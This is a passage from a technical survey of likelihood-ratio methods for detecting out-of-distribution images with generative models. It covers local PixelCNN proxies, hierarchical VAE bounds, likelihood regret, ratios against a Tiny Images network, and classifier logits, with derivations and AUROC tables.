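Zhang and colleagues derive it from a product of experts, a model that multiplies the probabilities given by several simpler models:

p_full(x) = p_local(x) · p_nonlocal(x) / Z

In a product, an image needs a high value from every expert to score highly overall. If the local expert gives 0.9 and the non-local one 0.1, the product is 0.09, whereas an equal mixture would give 0.5. This matches the intuition that a convincing image needs both plausible textures and a plausible overall arrangement. A non-local model is hard to build directly, but rearranging the equation gives p_nonlocal as proportional to p_full/p_local. The constant Z only shifts the threshold.

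The factorisation holds for any two models that give every image nonzero probability, because it defines p_nonlocal as their normalised ratio. It is therefore not evidence that what remains after the division is global structure, and that claim depends on the experiments.

Zhang and Wischik classify the local model as the OOD proxy. It is unusually easy to inspect because one can draw samples from it. The samples are consistent from one patch to the next but show no recognisable objects. The method thus assumes that outliers share the training data's local texture but not its global structure. House numbers have a global structure of their own, so the method works on them only if the full model's knowledge of how CIFAR-10 photographs are arranged is of little use in predicting house numbers.

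The average code lengths for models trained on CIFAR-10, in bits per dimension, support this:

| Test images | Full model | Local model | Saved by the full model | Saved per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 | about 400 bits |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 | about 0 bits |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 | about 60 bits |

The code lengths are rounded to two decimals, so each saving per image could be off by about 30 bits. Even so, seeing the whole image saves far more bits on CIFAR-10 than on either set of outliers.

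The ratio's AUROC was 0.969 on SVHN and 0.949 on CelebA, compared with 0.113 and 0.602 for the full model's likelihood. With FashionMNIST as the training data, the ratio's AUROC was 1.000 on both MNIST and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

The result on CelebA stands out because compressors do worse there. FLIF needs 4.19 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, the in-distribution data, and 4.44 for CelebA. The full model saves 1.07 bits per dimension over FLIF on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on CelebA, so a ratio against FLIF would, on average, rank CelebA as slightly more in-distribution. However, the paper's comparison table overstates the difference in AUROC. It lists 0.736 and 0.535 as the results of the FLIF correction on CelebA, but these are Serrà and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-100. Their CelebA figures are 0.863 with Glow and 0.776 with PixelCNN++, still below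 0.949.

CelebA results also depend on how researchers match the image sizes. *The Signal in the Noise* cites another detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when its designers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Zhang and colleagues shrank the CelebA portraits, which avoids the blur that enlargement adds. The 2026 experiments in *The Signal in the Noise* also used shrunken portraits but did not include the local ratio.

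### Choosing the size of the neighbourhood

The neighbourhood size h determines how much structure the proxy lacks, much as the noise rate does for a model of noised copies. As h grows, the local model approaches the full one, so the ratio approaches 1 and the score approaches 0 for every image. At h = 0, the local model uses no other pixels to predict each pixel. The proxy is then random noise with the training data's mix of pixel values, and the score is close to plain likelihood with a correction for brightness and colour.

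Code lengths for models trained on FashionMNIST show that the score shrinks. The table gives the average number of bits per dimension that the full model saves compared with local models of different sizes. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

| h | Pixels seen | FashionMNIST | MNIST | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
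| 4 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The negative values mean that the local model predicts the outliers better than the full model does. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since what the full model has learned about the shape of a shirt makes its predictions for a digit worse.

The average difference between clothing and digits is largest at h = 1, at 0.35 bits per dimension, compared with 0.12 at h = 3, the value Zhang and colleagues used. This suggests that the best h for the compressor they also built from the local model may not be the best for detection. It does not prove that h = 1 detects digits better, because AUROC also depends on how much individual scores vary, and the paper gives AUROC only for h = 3.

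If an outlier has unfamiliar texture, both models predict it badly, and the derivation doesn't establish which will do worse. All four of the paper's tests use outliers that are at least as simple as the training images or, like CelebA, similar in texture. The paper omits the reverse test, in which a model trained on house numbers is tested on photographs. It also omits CIFAR-100 because some of that dataset's classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10, so the method's performance on near outliers is unknown.

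This requires a modest amount of extra computation, since the designer trains two networks instead of one and runs both on each input. The local network takes less computation to run because the work for each pixel depends on the size of the neighbourhood, not the size of the image.

### Leaving details to the prior in a hierarchical VAE

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of hidden variables. To generate an image, it draws the top layer first, then each lower layer given the one above, and finally the pixels. The lower layers tend to encode edges and other details, while the upper layers tend to encode the overall content.

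*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model trained only on FashionMNIST's images of clothing can still reconstruct MNIST digits well, because its lower layers can describe almost any strokes. If the model infers only the upper layers from the digit and draws the lower ones from its prior, the reconstruction looks more like clothing. Similarly, when a model trained on CelebA reconstructs a portrait of someone in sunglasses, drawing more layers from the prior first turns the sunglasses into ordinary glasses and then removes them.

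The score measures how much the likelihood estimate suffers from this substitution. Write l for the lowest k layers of hidden variables and u for the layers above. A VAE can use any distribution r over the hidden variables to obtain a lower bound on its log-likelihood:

log p(x) ≥ E_r[log p(x | l, u) + log p(l | u) + log p(u) − log r(l, u)]

The ordinary ELBO takes r = q(l, u | x), so the encoder infers every layer from the image. The limited bound, which Maaløe and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes r = p(l | u) q(u | x). The encoder then infers only the upper layers, and the prior fills in the rest. The term log p(l | u) cancels, leaving

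ELBO_k(x) = E_r[log p(x | l, u) + log p(u) − log q(u | x)]

Havtorn and colleagues use the difference ELBO(x) − ELBO_k(x) and flag high values. Each bound equals log p(x) minus the divergence between its r and the true posterior, the distribution of hidden variables given the image. Subtracting them removes log p(x):

ELBO(x) − ELBO_k(x) = KL(p(l | u) q(u | x) ‖ p(l, u | x)) − KL(q(l, u | x) ‖ p(l, u | x))

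The difference is large when an image's details are not the ones the model would expect from its overall content.

The subtraction also addresses the difference in size between layers. In the model for colour images, the lowest hidden layer has 32,768 values and the highest has 32, so the highest layer has almost no influence on the ordinary ELBO. If that layer holds most of the semantic information, the ELBO is a poor way to detect when that information is missing.

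### Which bound stands for the training data

A low score means OOD in the convention used here, so the sign has to change:

S(x) = ELBO_k(x) − ELBO(x)

The limited bound therefore takes the place of log p_in, and the full ELBO takes the place of log p_proxy. This reverses the local ratio, where the limited model is the proxy. The local model captures details but not their arrangement, so it describes outliers as well as the full model does. The limited bound instead retains an image's overall content but cannot adjust the details separately, so it suits only images whose details follow from their content, as they usually do in the training data.

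Each bound must be normalised before it defines a distribution. Both lie below log p(x), so the exponential of each sums to at most one over all possible images, and dividing by that sum gives a distribution. The proxy obtained from the full ELBO is close to the trained model, which is a reasonable model of outliers like house numbers because it gives them high probabilities.

Havtorn and colleagues write that their score assumes outliers differ from the training data in high-level features, and that it would probably fail if the difference lay in low-level statistics. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the method makes no explicit assumptions about OOD data. They also describe a complementary bound that infers the lower layers and uses the prior for the upper ones. This bound might help when the difference is in low-level statistics, but they do not test it.

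They also suggest that removing log p(x) ends the reliance on likelihood. A small example shows that it need not. Let z_2 come from N(0, 1), let z_1 be z_2 plus independent noise from N(0, 1), and let x be z_1 plus another such draw. With exact inference and k = 1, a direct calculation gives

log p(x) = −1.47 − 0.17x²

S(x) = −0.32 − 0.11x²

The ratio and the likelihood rank every input in the same order, so the ratio would miss outliers clustered near zero just as likelihood does. Any advantage over likelihood has to come from how a particular network divides information between its layers.

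### Results with hierarchical VAEs

The limited bound is a very bad estimate of likelihood. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the ordinary ELBO gives an average of 3.74 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.62 for SVHN. When the prior fills in the lowest two layers, these rise to 54.3 and 64.0, far more than the 8 bits per dimension needed to store the images uncompressed. But detection depends on the size of the increase, which is larger for SVHN (61.4 bits per dimension) than for CIFAR-10 (50.6).

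This gives an AUROC of 0.811 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.083 for the ELBO and 0.693 for the limited bound alone. BIVA, a deeper model with ten hidden layers, reaches 0.891. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the ratio gives 0.964, or 0.984 when the ELBO is replaced by a tighter bound that averages over 250 samples of the hidden variables. With the FashionMNIST model, the ratio also reaches 0.998 against NotMNIST and 0.974 against KMNIST.

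These results depend on the choice of k, the number of layers left to the prior. Havtorn and colleagues report the value of k with the highest AUROC for each set of outliers, which requires labelled outliers. For practical use, they propose computing the score for every k and flagging an input if any score is unusual for in-distribution data, but they give no results for this rule. Checking several scores also raises the false-alarm rate unless the thresholds are made stricter.

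The ratio can worsen detection where likelihood already works. For a model trained on SVHN and tested with CIFAR-10 outliers, the AUROC falls from 0.992 with the ELBO to 0.939 with the ratio. *Resultant* (2024) raises the same concern about detectors designed for hard pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Another weakness is posterior collapse, in which a VAE learns to ignore some of its hidden variables. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE*, find that it seriously limits detection with hierarchical VAEs. The formula for the limited bound shows why. If the upper layers have collapsed, q(u | x) equals p(u) for every image, and the bound becomes

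ELBO_k(x) = E_p(l,u)[log p(x | l, u)]

This compares the image with random samples from the model and uses no inference about its content at all.

Li and colleagues respond with a model that strengthens the connections between the image and its hidden layers. Their score, the adaptive likelihood ratio, selectively combines information from several layers, so it does not depend on one choice of k. They report that it significantly outperforms earlier unsupervised detectors. *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) examines how to divide hidden dimensions among the layers for OOD detection.

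The method also needs a hierarchy in which each layer's prior depends on the layer above. *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior* (2023) notes that the ratio is hard to apply to its model, which arranges its layers differently. Using another score, that model reached 0.897 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, compared with 0.984 for the hierarchical ratio.

Scoring an image at every level of a model with L layers takes L − 1 passes through the network. Training took about two days on one graphics card for the simpler model and a week for BIVA. The method needs no second model, so it requires no other training.

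### Refitting the encoder to each input

Xiao and colleagues, whose tests of the noised-copy ratio on VAEs appeared earlier, designed a score for ordinary VAEs with one layer of hidden variables. They call it likelihood regret, after the idea in online learning of how much a learner would have gained by following the best strategy in hindsight. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained VAE.
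2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder to maximise the ELBO of this one image.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second, and flag the image if the gain is large.

The trained encoder should already be close to the best one for an image like those it was trained on, so adjusting it should gain little. An unfamiliar image leaves more room for improvement. Reversing the sign gives a score in the usual form:

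S(x) = ELBO(x; trained encoder) − ELBO(x; refitted encoder)

The refitted bound replaces the proxy, so Xiao and colleagues interpret regret as a log-likelihood ratio, but one whose second term is re-optimised for every input.

### The generalised likelihood ratio

Statisticians have long used a similar construction when a hypothesis leaves some parameter unknown. The generalised likelihood ratio replaces the unknown parameter with whichever value makes the observed data most probable. If the alternative is a family of distributions p_τ, the score is

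S(x) = log p_in(x) − max_τ log p_τ(x)

The one-dimensional example from the first section shows what this can achieve. In-distribution data follow N(0, 1), and outliers are centred on zero with an unknown standard deviation. For a single value x, the most probable choice is τ = |x|, which gives

S(x) = 1/2 + log |x| − x²/2

This is highest at |x| = 1 and falls on either side, so the detector flags both values too close to zero and values too far from it. Numerical integration gives an AUROC of about 0.93 on the narrow outliers and 0.71 on the wide ones. The best possible values are 0.937 and 0.795, but each fixed proxy that achieved the best value on one kind of outlier did far worse than guessing on the other.

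The drawback is that the second term does not correspond to any single distribution. The maximised density at each x is 0.242/|x|, and the area under this curve is infinite both near zero and far out. The curve cannot be normalised, so there is no proxy distribution to sample from and the Neyman–Pearson lemma does not apply. The detector is a compromise across a family of possible outlier distributions and need not be the best test for any of them.

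The family also has to be limited. If the mean were free as well, the alternative could have its mean at x and a width shrinking towards zero. The second term would then be infinite for every input, so the score could not distinguish between inputs.

### What regret measures

Likelihood regret resembles this construction but maximises over something else. The encoder is not part of the VAE's model of images. It only affects how tightly the ELBO bounds the likelihood that the decoder and prior already define. Writing both bounds as log p(x) minus a divergence, as before, gives

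regret(x) = KL(q_trained ‖ p(z | x)) − KL(q_refitted ‖ p(z | x))

Regret therefore measures how badly the trained encoder infers the hidden variables of a given image. An encoder that made perfect inferences for every image would have zero regret on outliers too, so improving the encoder could make detection worse. Improving the likelihood estimates could have the same effect. Xiao and colleagues estimate both likelihoods by averaging over several samples from the encoder. With enough samples, both estimates would approach the same log p(x), and the difference between them would vanish.

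Because the decoder is fixed, the refitted bound stays below log p(x) however much the encoder changes. Its exponential therefore sums to at most one over all images and can be normalised, as with the hierarchical ratio. The implied proxy is again close to the trained model.

Refitting the decoder as well removes this limit. The VAE could then, in principle, memorise each input and give it a probability close to one. The second term would be nearly the same for all images, and the score would reduce to plain likelihood. When Xiao and colleagues tried this, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.875 to 0.195, close to the 0.193 of likelihood. On random static it fell to 0.002, although likelihood detects static perfectly. This is probably because the VAE cannot memorise static in a few optimisation steps, so the gain is small and static is scored as in-distribution.

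### Results and cost of likelihood regret

The next table compares the AUROC of all three criteria with that of plain likelihood under the same kind of model. The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between methods mean little. A dash marks a pair that the relevant paper did not test.

| Score | FashionMNIST, MNIST outliers | CIFAR-10, SVHN outliers | CIFAR-10, CelebA outliers | SVHN, CIFAR-10 outliers |
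|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN likelihood | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.602 | – |
| Local ratio | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.949 | – |
| Hierarchical VAE likelihood | 0.268 | 0.083 | – | 0.992 |
| Hierarchical ratio | 0.984 | 0.811 | – | 0.939 |
| VAE likelihood | 0.201 | 0.193 | 0.465 | 0.982 |
| Likelihood regret | 0.988 | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.924 |

Regret fixes the well-known failures but, like the hierarchical ratio, loses some accuracy on the pair that likelihood already handles. Its lowest scores for the CIFAR-10 model are 0.714 on CelebA and 0.691 on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. Xiao and colleagues explain that these images have textures similar to CIFAR-10's, which makes them hard for any generative model trained without labels to detect.

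The main advantage of regret is its consistency across different kinds of outlier. With the same VAE, the PNG correction scored slightly higher than regret on SVHN, at 0.912, but only 0.032 on static, where regret scored 0.994. Regret also scored 0.974 on images of a single colour, which likelihood ranks as highly typical. The generalised likelihood ratio in one dimension involves a similar trade-off, with some loss on each kind of outlier but no complete failure on any.

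Likelihood regret works less well with large networks. When Xiao and colleagues gave the VAE four times as many channels, the AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.875 to 0.790. The larger network had overfitted its training images, so its encoder fit new CIFAR-10 images less well, which raised their regret.

The designer trains only one model, but each input needs its own optimisation. Xiao and colleagues used 100 steps to adjust the whole encoder. Adjusting only the mean and variance of the hidden variables took 300 steps and did slightly worse, scoring 0.843 on SVHN. They report that each image takes under 0.3 seconds on average, about as long as one likelihood estimate, and consider this acceptable. At 0.3 seconds each, 10,000 images would take 50 minutes.

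Havtorn and colleagues object that refitting takes too much computation for large hierarchical VAEs, and that optimising each example separately prevents the usual speed-up from processing many at once. In 2026 *The Signal in the Noise* also criticised the amount of computation, but credited regret with not needing a background model trained on outliers. It did not include regret in its experiments.

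## A model of general natural images

The scores in the previous section take both likelihoods from the training data. Schirrmeister and colleagues take the second one from a model of other images. They used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures that its creators gathered through internet search engines. The method has three steps:

1. Train a generative network on Tiny Images.
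2. Train a network with the same architecture on the in-distribution data.
3. Subtract the general network's log-likelihood, log p_general(x), from the in-distribution network's, log p_in(x), and flag inputs with low scores.

The proxy is the distribution of images in the general collection, so the method assumes that outliers are other natural images. This assumption suits a camera that may photograph unexpected objects better than one whose sensor may fail. A single general network can also serve as the proxy for many training sets.

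### What image models have in common

Schirrmeister and colleagues chose this proxy because of a hypothesis about why likelihood fails. They propose that a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, learns much the same relations between neighbouring pixels from any set of photographs, for example that they usually have similar colours. These low-level features dominate the likelihood, so the objects in the picture hardly affect it.

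To test this, they trained separate Glow networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images. For every pair of networks, the rank correlation between their likelihoods was above 0.96. A network trained only on house numbers ranks images in nearly the same order as one trained on animals and vehicles. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) found that both Glow and a diffusion model gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, whichever dataset the model was trained on.

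Simple statistics reproduce much of this ranking. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how far each pixel differs from the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, estimated how common each difference is, and added up the log-probabilities over the image. The total had a correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. Likelihoods from small Glow networks that treat an image as sixteen unrelated 8 × 8 patches had correlations above 0.95.

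Another experiment separated low-level features from content. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looks much more like the image that supplied the phases, because phases determine where edges fall. But the likelihoods of the combined images had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the phases.

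The architecture also affects how likelihood ranks images. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional blocks with fully connected ones, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, likelihood's AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81. But the fully connected network was a much worse density model, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between the rankings of CIFAR-10 images by untrained and trained Glow networks. For PixelCNN++ the correlation was only 0.02, so its ranking comes from training.

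If two networks' log-likelihoods agree this closely, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the detector must rely on what remains. If they have equal variance and a linear correlation of 0.96, the variance of their difference is 2 × (1 − 0.96), or 8%, of the variance of either one.

### Results with Glow

The table gives AUROC on held-out images, with and without the general network. LSUN is the collection of scene photographs mentioned earlier.

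| Training data | Outliers | Likelihood | Ratio to Tiny Images network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.103 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.663 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.528 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 1.000 |

The ratio fixes the failure on house numbers and, unlike the PNG correction, does not hurt detection when the training data are house numbers. It helps much less on near outliers, and is barely better than guessing when the training data are CIFAR-100 and the outliers are CIFAR-10.

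Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, whose entropy identity appeared earlier, explain the gain on simple images. Write Q for the outliers and R for the general network's distribution. The average score on outliers is

E_Q[log p_in − log p_general] = KL(Q ‖ R) − KL(Q ‖ p_in)

The outliers' entropy cancels, so simple images no longer get high scores just for being simple. The outliers' average score is low if the general network fits them well and the in-distribution network fits them badly.

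The detector probably does poorly on CIFAR-100 because a network trained on CIFAR-10 has mostly learned low-level features that both datasets share, so it also predicts CIFAR-100 images well. The proxy is a less likely cause, because the general collection, Tiny Images, contains the kind of image that the detector misses. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) notes that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of Tiny Images.

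Schirrmeister and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 detector to rank 120,000 pictures from Tiny Images. The pictures with the highest likelihood were a single colour, while those with the highest ratio were simple and bluish, though some did show birds and planes. The general network had removed part of the preference for simple images, but the score still depended heavily on colour.

### How much of the score is estimation error

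The general network compresses CIFAR-10 test images to 3.41 bits per dimension, and the CIFAR-10 network compresses them to 3.36. The difference of 0.05 bits per dimension is about 150 bits per image, out of a total of more than 10,000 bits.

Even this small difference is larger than exact densities would allow, because the proxy contains in-distribution data, which caps the score. Tiny Images has 79.3 million images, including the 60,000 in CIFAR-10, so at least one in 1,322 comes from CIFAR-10. With exact densities, the score could therefore never exceed log2(1,322), or about 10 bits.

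Most of the 150 bits must therefore come from imperfect modelling. A network of limited size that models every kind of picture will model CIFAR-10 less well than one that specialises in it. In practice, the score measures how much an image benefits from that specialisation. The score can still detect outliers, since a network specialised in animals and vehicles should have little advantage over the general one on house numbers, but the guarantee of the Neyman–Pearson lemma does not cover this use.

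The modelling errors also have to be similar in the two networks. Write e_in(x) and e_general(x) for the errors in the two log-likelihoods. The estimated score is

Ŝ(x) = S(x) + e_in(x) − e_general(x)

Equal errors cancel, however large they are. Unequal errors can easily exceed a signal of 0.05 bits per dimension.

Schirrmeister and colleagues showed this by mixing architectures. The next table gives AUROC for detectors trained on CIFAR-10, with the in-distribution network named first and the general network second.

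| Outliers | Glow, Glow | Glow, PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++, PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.939 | 0.166 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| LSUN | 0.892 | 0.168 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.668 | 0.534 | 0.635 | 0.575 |

Replacing the general Glow network with PixelCNN++ cut the AUROC on SVHN from 0.939 to 0.166, although PixelCNN++ is the better density model. Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute the drop to PixelCNN++'s advantage over Glow, which is very large on the CIFAR datasets and smaller on SVHN. The mixed score equals the matched Glow score minus this advantage, so it drops most for CIFAR-10 images.

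This example uses invented numbers to show how the ranking reverses. Suppose the matched score is 0.05 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image and −0.05 for a house number, and PixelCNN++ needs 0.3 fewer bits per dimension than Glow for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.1 fewer for the house number. Subtracting these differences gives mixed scores of −0.25 and −0.15, so the detector flags the CIFAR-10 image first instead of the house number.

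When PixelCNN++ is the in-distribution network and Glow is the general one, the same advantage is added to the score, which raises the scores of CIFAR-10 images. This happens to help against SVHN and LSUN but not against CIFAR-100, where the AUROC falls from 0.635 to 0.575. The good results in the last column therefore depend partly on which outliers Schirrmeister and colleagues tested.

To save time, Schirrmeister and colleagues initialized each in-distribution network with the general network's weights and then fine-tuned it. For CIFAR-100, this gave an AUROC about 6 percentage points higher than training a new network from scratch for twice as long. They attribute the gain to better cancellation between similar networks.

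### Scoring by Glow's last scale

A designer without a suitable general collection can try to isolate high-level features within a single network. Glow processes an image in three stages, called scales. After each of the first two, it sets half of the values aside as finished noise and passes the rest on. Of the 3,072 noise values for a CIFAR-10 image, 1,536 come from the first scale, 768 from the second and 768 from the third. The log-likelihood is the sum of three contributions:

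log p(x) = c_1(x) + c_2(x) + c_3(x)

Schirrmeister and colleagues found that the last scale carries most of the information about objects. When they swapped the last-scale noise of a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image and ran the network backwards, the class of each new image depended entirely on that noise. But the first two scales dominate the total likelihood. Across networks trained on different datasets, the average correlation was 0.99 for the full likelihood but only 0.26 for the last scale's contribution, c_3.

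They therefore use c_3 alone as the score. In their version of Glow, the noise at each scale is independent of the rest, so c_3 is the log-density of the 768 values that enter the last scale. Thresholding c_3 is again a likelihood test with a uniform proxy, but in different coordinates. The implied outliers have the training data's low-level detail, but their coarse content is spread evenly over the available range.

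With CIFAR-10 as the training data, this score reached an AUROC of 0.929 on SVHN, 0.828 on LSUN and 0.600 on CIFAR-100. It needs no general images or second network, yet its AUROC on SVHN is within 0.01 of the ratio's.

### Training against the general images

So far the general images influence only the second network. Schirrmeister and colleagues also use them to train the first one, by adding an outlier loss to its ordinary training objective. For each general image x_g, the loss is

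L = −λ log σ([log p_general(x_g) − log p_in(x_g)] / T)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The expression inside the logarithm is the two networks' estimate of the probability that x_g belongs to the general collection. Minimising the loss lowers the in-distribution network's likelihood for general images.

The temperature T determines how far the loss pushes the two networks' log-likelihoods apart. With T = 1, the loss would practically vanish once the general network's log-likelihood exceeded the other network's by about ten. Schirrmeister and colleagues used T = 1,000, so the loss keeps widening the gap until it reaches several thousand. They chose T and the weight λ = 6,000 in a short manual search.

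The following table compares the scores for CIFAR-10 with and without the outlier loss. The last column shows results for a classifier that learns to distinguish CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images and uses no likelihoods.

| Outliers | Ratio, no outlier loss | Likelihood, outlier loss | Last scale, outlier loss | Ratio, outlier loss | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.93 |
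| LSUN | 0.892 | 0.949 | 0.951 | 0.941 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.668 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.845 | 0.89 |

The loss raises the ratio's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.668 to 0.845, and the classifier scores even higher. All of these detectors learn from the same general collection, so 0.668 is low because of how the two Glow networks estimate the ratio, not because the proxy lacks information.

Training with the outlier loss also makes the second network less important. The first network's likelihood alone then does slightly better than the ratio on LSUN and CIFAR-100. The first network no longer models the training distribution, because the loss has trained it to assign low likelihood to general images.

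A binary classifier trained to tell CIFAR-10 from other photographs must learn something about their content. It cannot just detect noisy pixels, as the classifier that Ren and colleagues trained against noised copies could.

Training directly against the proxy does not always improve detection of outliers that differ from it. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the outlier loss raised the ratio's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.528 to 0.598, but lowered it on SVHN from 0.874 to 0.822. The classifier scored only 0.73 on SVHN. House numbers are probably rare among Tiny Images, so a network trained against that collection sees few examples of them as outliers.

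### Using the difference between two densities

In *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows*, Schmier, Koethe and Straehle (2022) object to dividing two estimated densities at all, because the estimates are noisy where both densities are small and the networks had few training examples. If both true densities are one in a billion and one estimate is a thousand times too high, the ratio is wrong by a factor of a thousand, while the difference is only about one in a million.

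They train a single flow to give high likelihood to the training data and low likelihood to a contrast set, for which they use ImageNet. The best solution is proportional to p_in − p_contrast wherever this is positive, and zero elsewhere. The logarithm of that difference is

log(p_in − p_contrast) = log p_in + log(1 − p_contrast/p_in)

The last term depends only on the ratio of the two densities. It tends to zero where the training density is far higher than the contrast density, so the score there is close to plain likelihood. The term falls without limit as the two densities approach each other. The method thus combines a uniform proxy with a proxy made of general images.

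Schmier and colleagues applied the flow to features from a network pretrained on ImageNet rather than to pixels. After training on CIFAR-10's deer class, the flow separated deer from most other classes better than likelihood or the ratio did. Deer and horses were hard to tell apart with every method.

### Brain scans and a more specific proxy

Schirrmeister and colleagues also tested the ratio on BRATS, a dataset of brain images from four types of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. They used one type as the in-distribution data and the other three as outliers.

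Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.533, and Glow's last scale gave 0.592. The ratio to the Tiny Images network reached 0.683, even though natural images and brain scans have little in common. With a general network trained on BRATS itself, the ratio reached 0.783. Schirrmeister and colleagues conclude that training the general network on data from the more specific domain improves detection further.

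However, they trained the BRATS network on all four types of scan, including the three that served as outliers. With exact densities, such a mixture would give the best possible ranking, by Bitterwolf and colleagues' lemma. The figure of 0.783 therefore measures how well this ratio works when the designer already has examples of the real outliers. A proxy made from other medical images, without those three types, would be a fairer test of whether a related domain is enough.

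### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In mid-2020 the creators of Tiny Images withdrew the dataset. Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* (2020) reports that Abeba Birhane and Vinay Uday Prabhu had found racist and misogynistic terms among its labels. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, the dataset also contained pornographic pictures, including some taken without consent. The creators apologised and asked other researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they blamed automated collection based on a list of nouns, and said that the images were too many and too small to inspect reliably by hand.

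CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 remain standard benchmarks, so researchers needed another source of general images. The *outlier exposure* code repository by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offers a cleaned subset of 300,000 Tiny Images. They removed pictures with divisive metadata and those from the classes of CIFAR and of two scene datasets often used as test outliers. Others switched to OpenImages, a collection of photographs. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) used it as the main source of training outliers, but also reported results with Tiny Images for comparison with earlier work. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose OpenImages because it is large and varied and consists mainly of natural images, and wrote in 2022 that no replacement for Tiny Images had yet become established.

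These replacements supply training outliers for classifiers rather than data for fitting a second density model. A density ratio may be more sensitive to the choice of replacement. Tiny Images shares its source and image size with the CIFAR datasets, so its low-level features closely match theirs. Photographs from elsewhere, shrunk to the same size, could differ slightly in sharpness or noise, and those differences would not cancel in the ratio.

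### Larger pretrained models

A large pretrained image generator would be a natural successor to the Tiny Images network. A copy fine-tuned on the in-distribution data would provide the numerator of the ratio, and the two models would have the same architecture. Zhang and colleagues do this for text, dividing the likelihood under a fine-tuned language model by the likelihood under the original pretrained model.

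In recent work on images, Hölle and colleagues estimate the ratio directly from a network's features with the help of sample outliers, without fitting either density. In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari et al. (2026) instead measure how uncertain a diffusion model is about the clean image behind a noisy one. They report that existing diffusion-based detectors often fail on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the pair on which the Tiny Images ratio was also weak. It remains open whether a much larger general model would improve the ratio on such near outliers. Greater accuracy alone might not be enough, since pairing Glow with the more accurate PixelCNN++ gave worse results than pairing it with a second Glow network.

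## Classifiers trained against sample outliers, and ratios of features

A ratio of two density models is reliable only if their errors cancel. Training one network to estimate the ratio without modelling either density avoids this condition. An ordinary classifier trained to tell in-distribution data from samples of the proxy outlier distribution already estimates the ratio this way.

### From cross-entropy loss to likelihood ratio

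Let d(x) be the classifier's probability that x is in-distribution, and let π be the share of in-distribution examples in its training set. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, whose expected value is

−π E_in[log d(x)] − (1 − π) E_proxy[log(1 − d(x))]

A flexible enough classifier can set d(x) separately for each x. The contribution of a single x to the loss is −a log d − b log(1 − d), where a = π p_in(x) and b = (1 − π) p_proxy(x). Setting the derivative to zero gives a/d = b/(1 − d), so the best odds, d/(1 − d), equal a/b. Taking logarithms gives

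log [d(x)/(1 − d(x))] = log p_in(x) − log p_proxy(x) + log [π/(1 − π)]

The left side is the logit, the network's output before it is converted to a probability. It equals the likelihood-ratio score plus a constant. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) notes that recovering the ratio itself requires correcting the odds for unequal class sizes. A detector that only ranks inputs doesn't need this correction.

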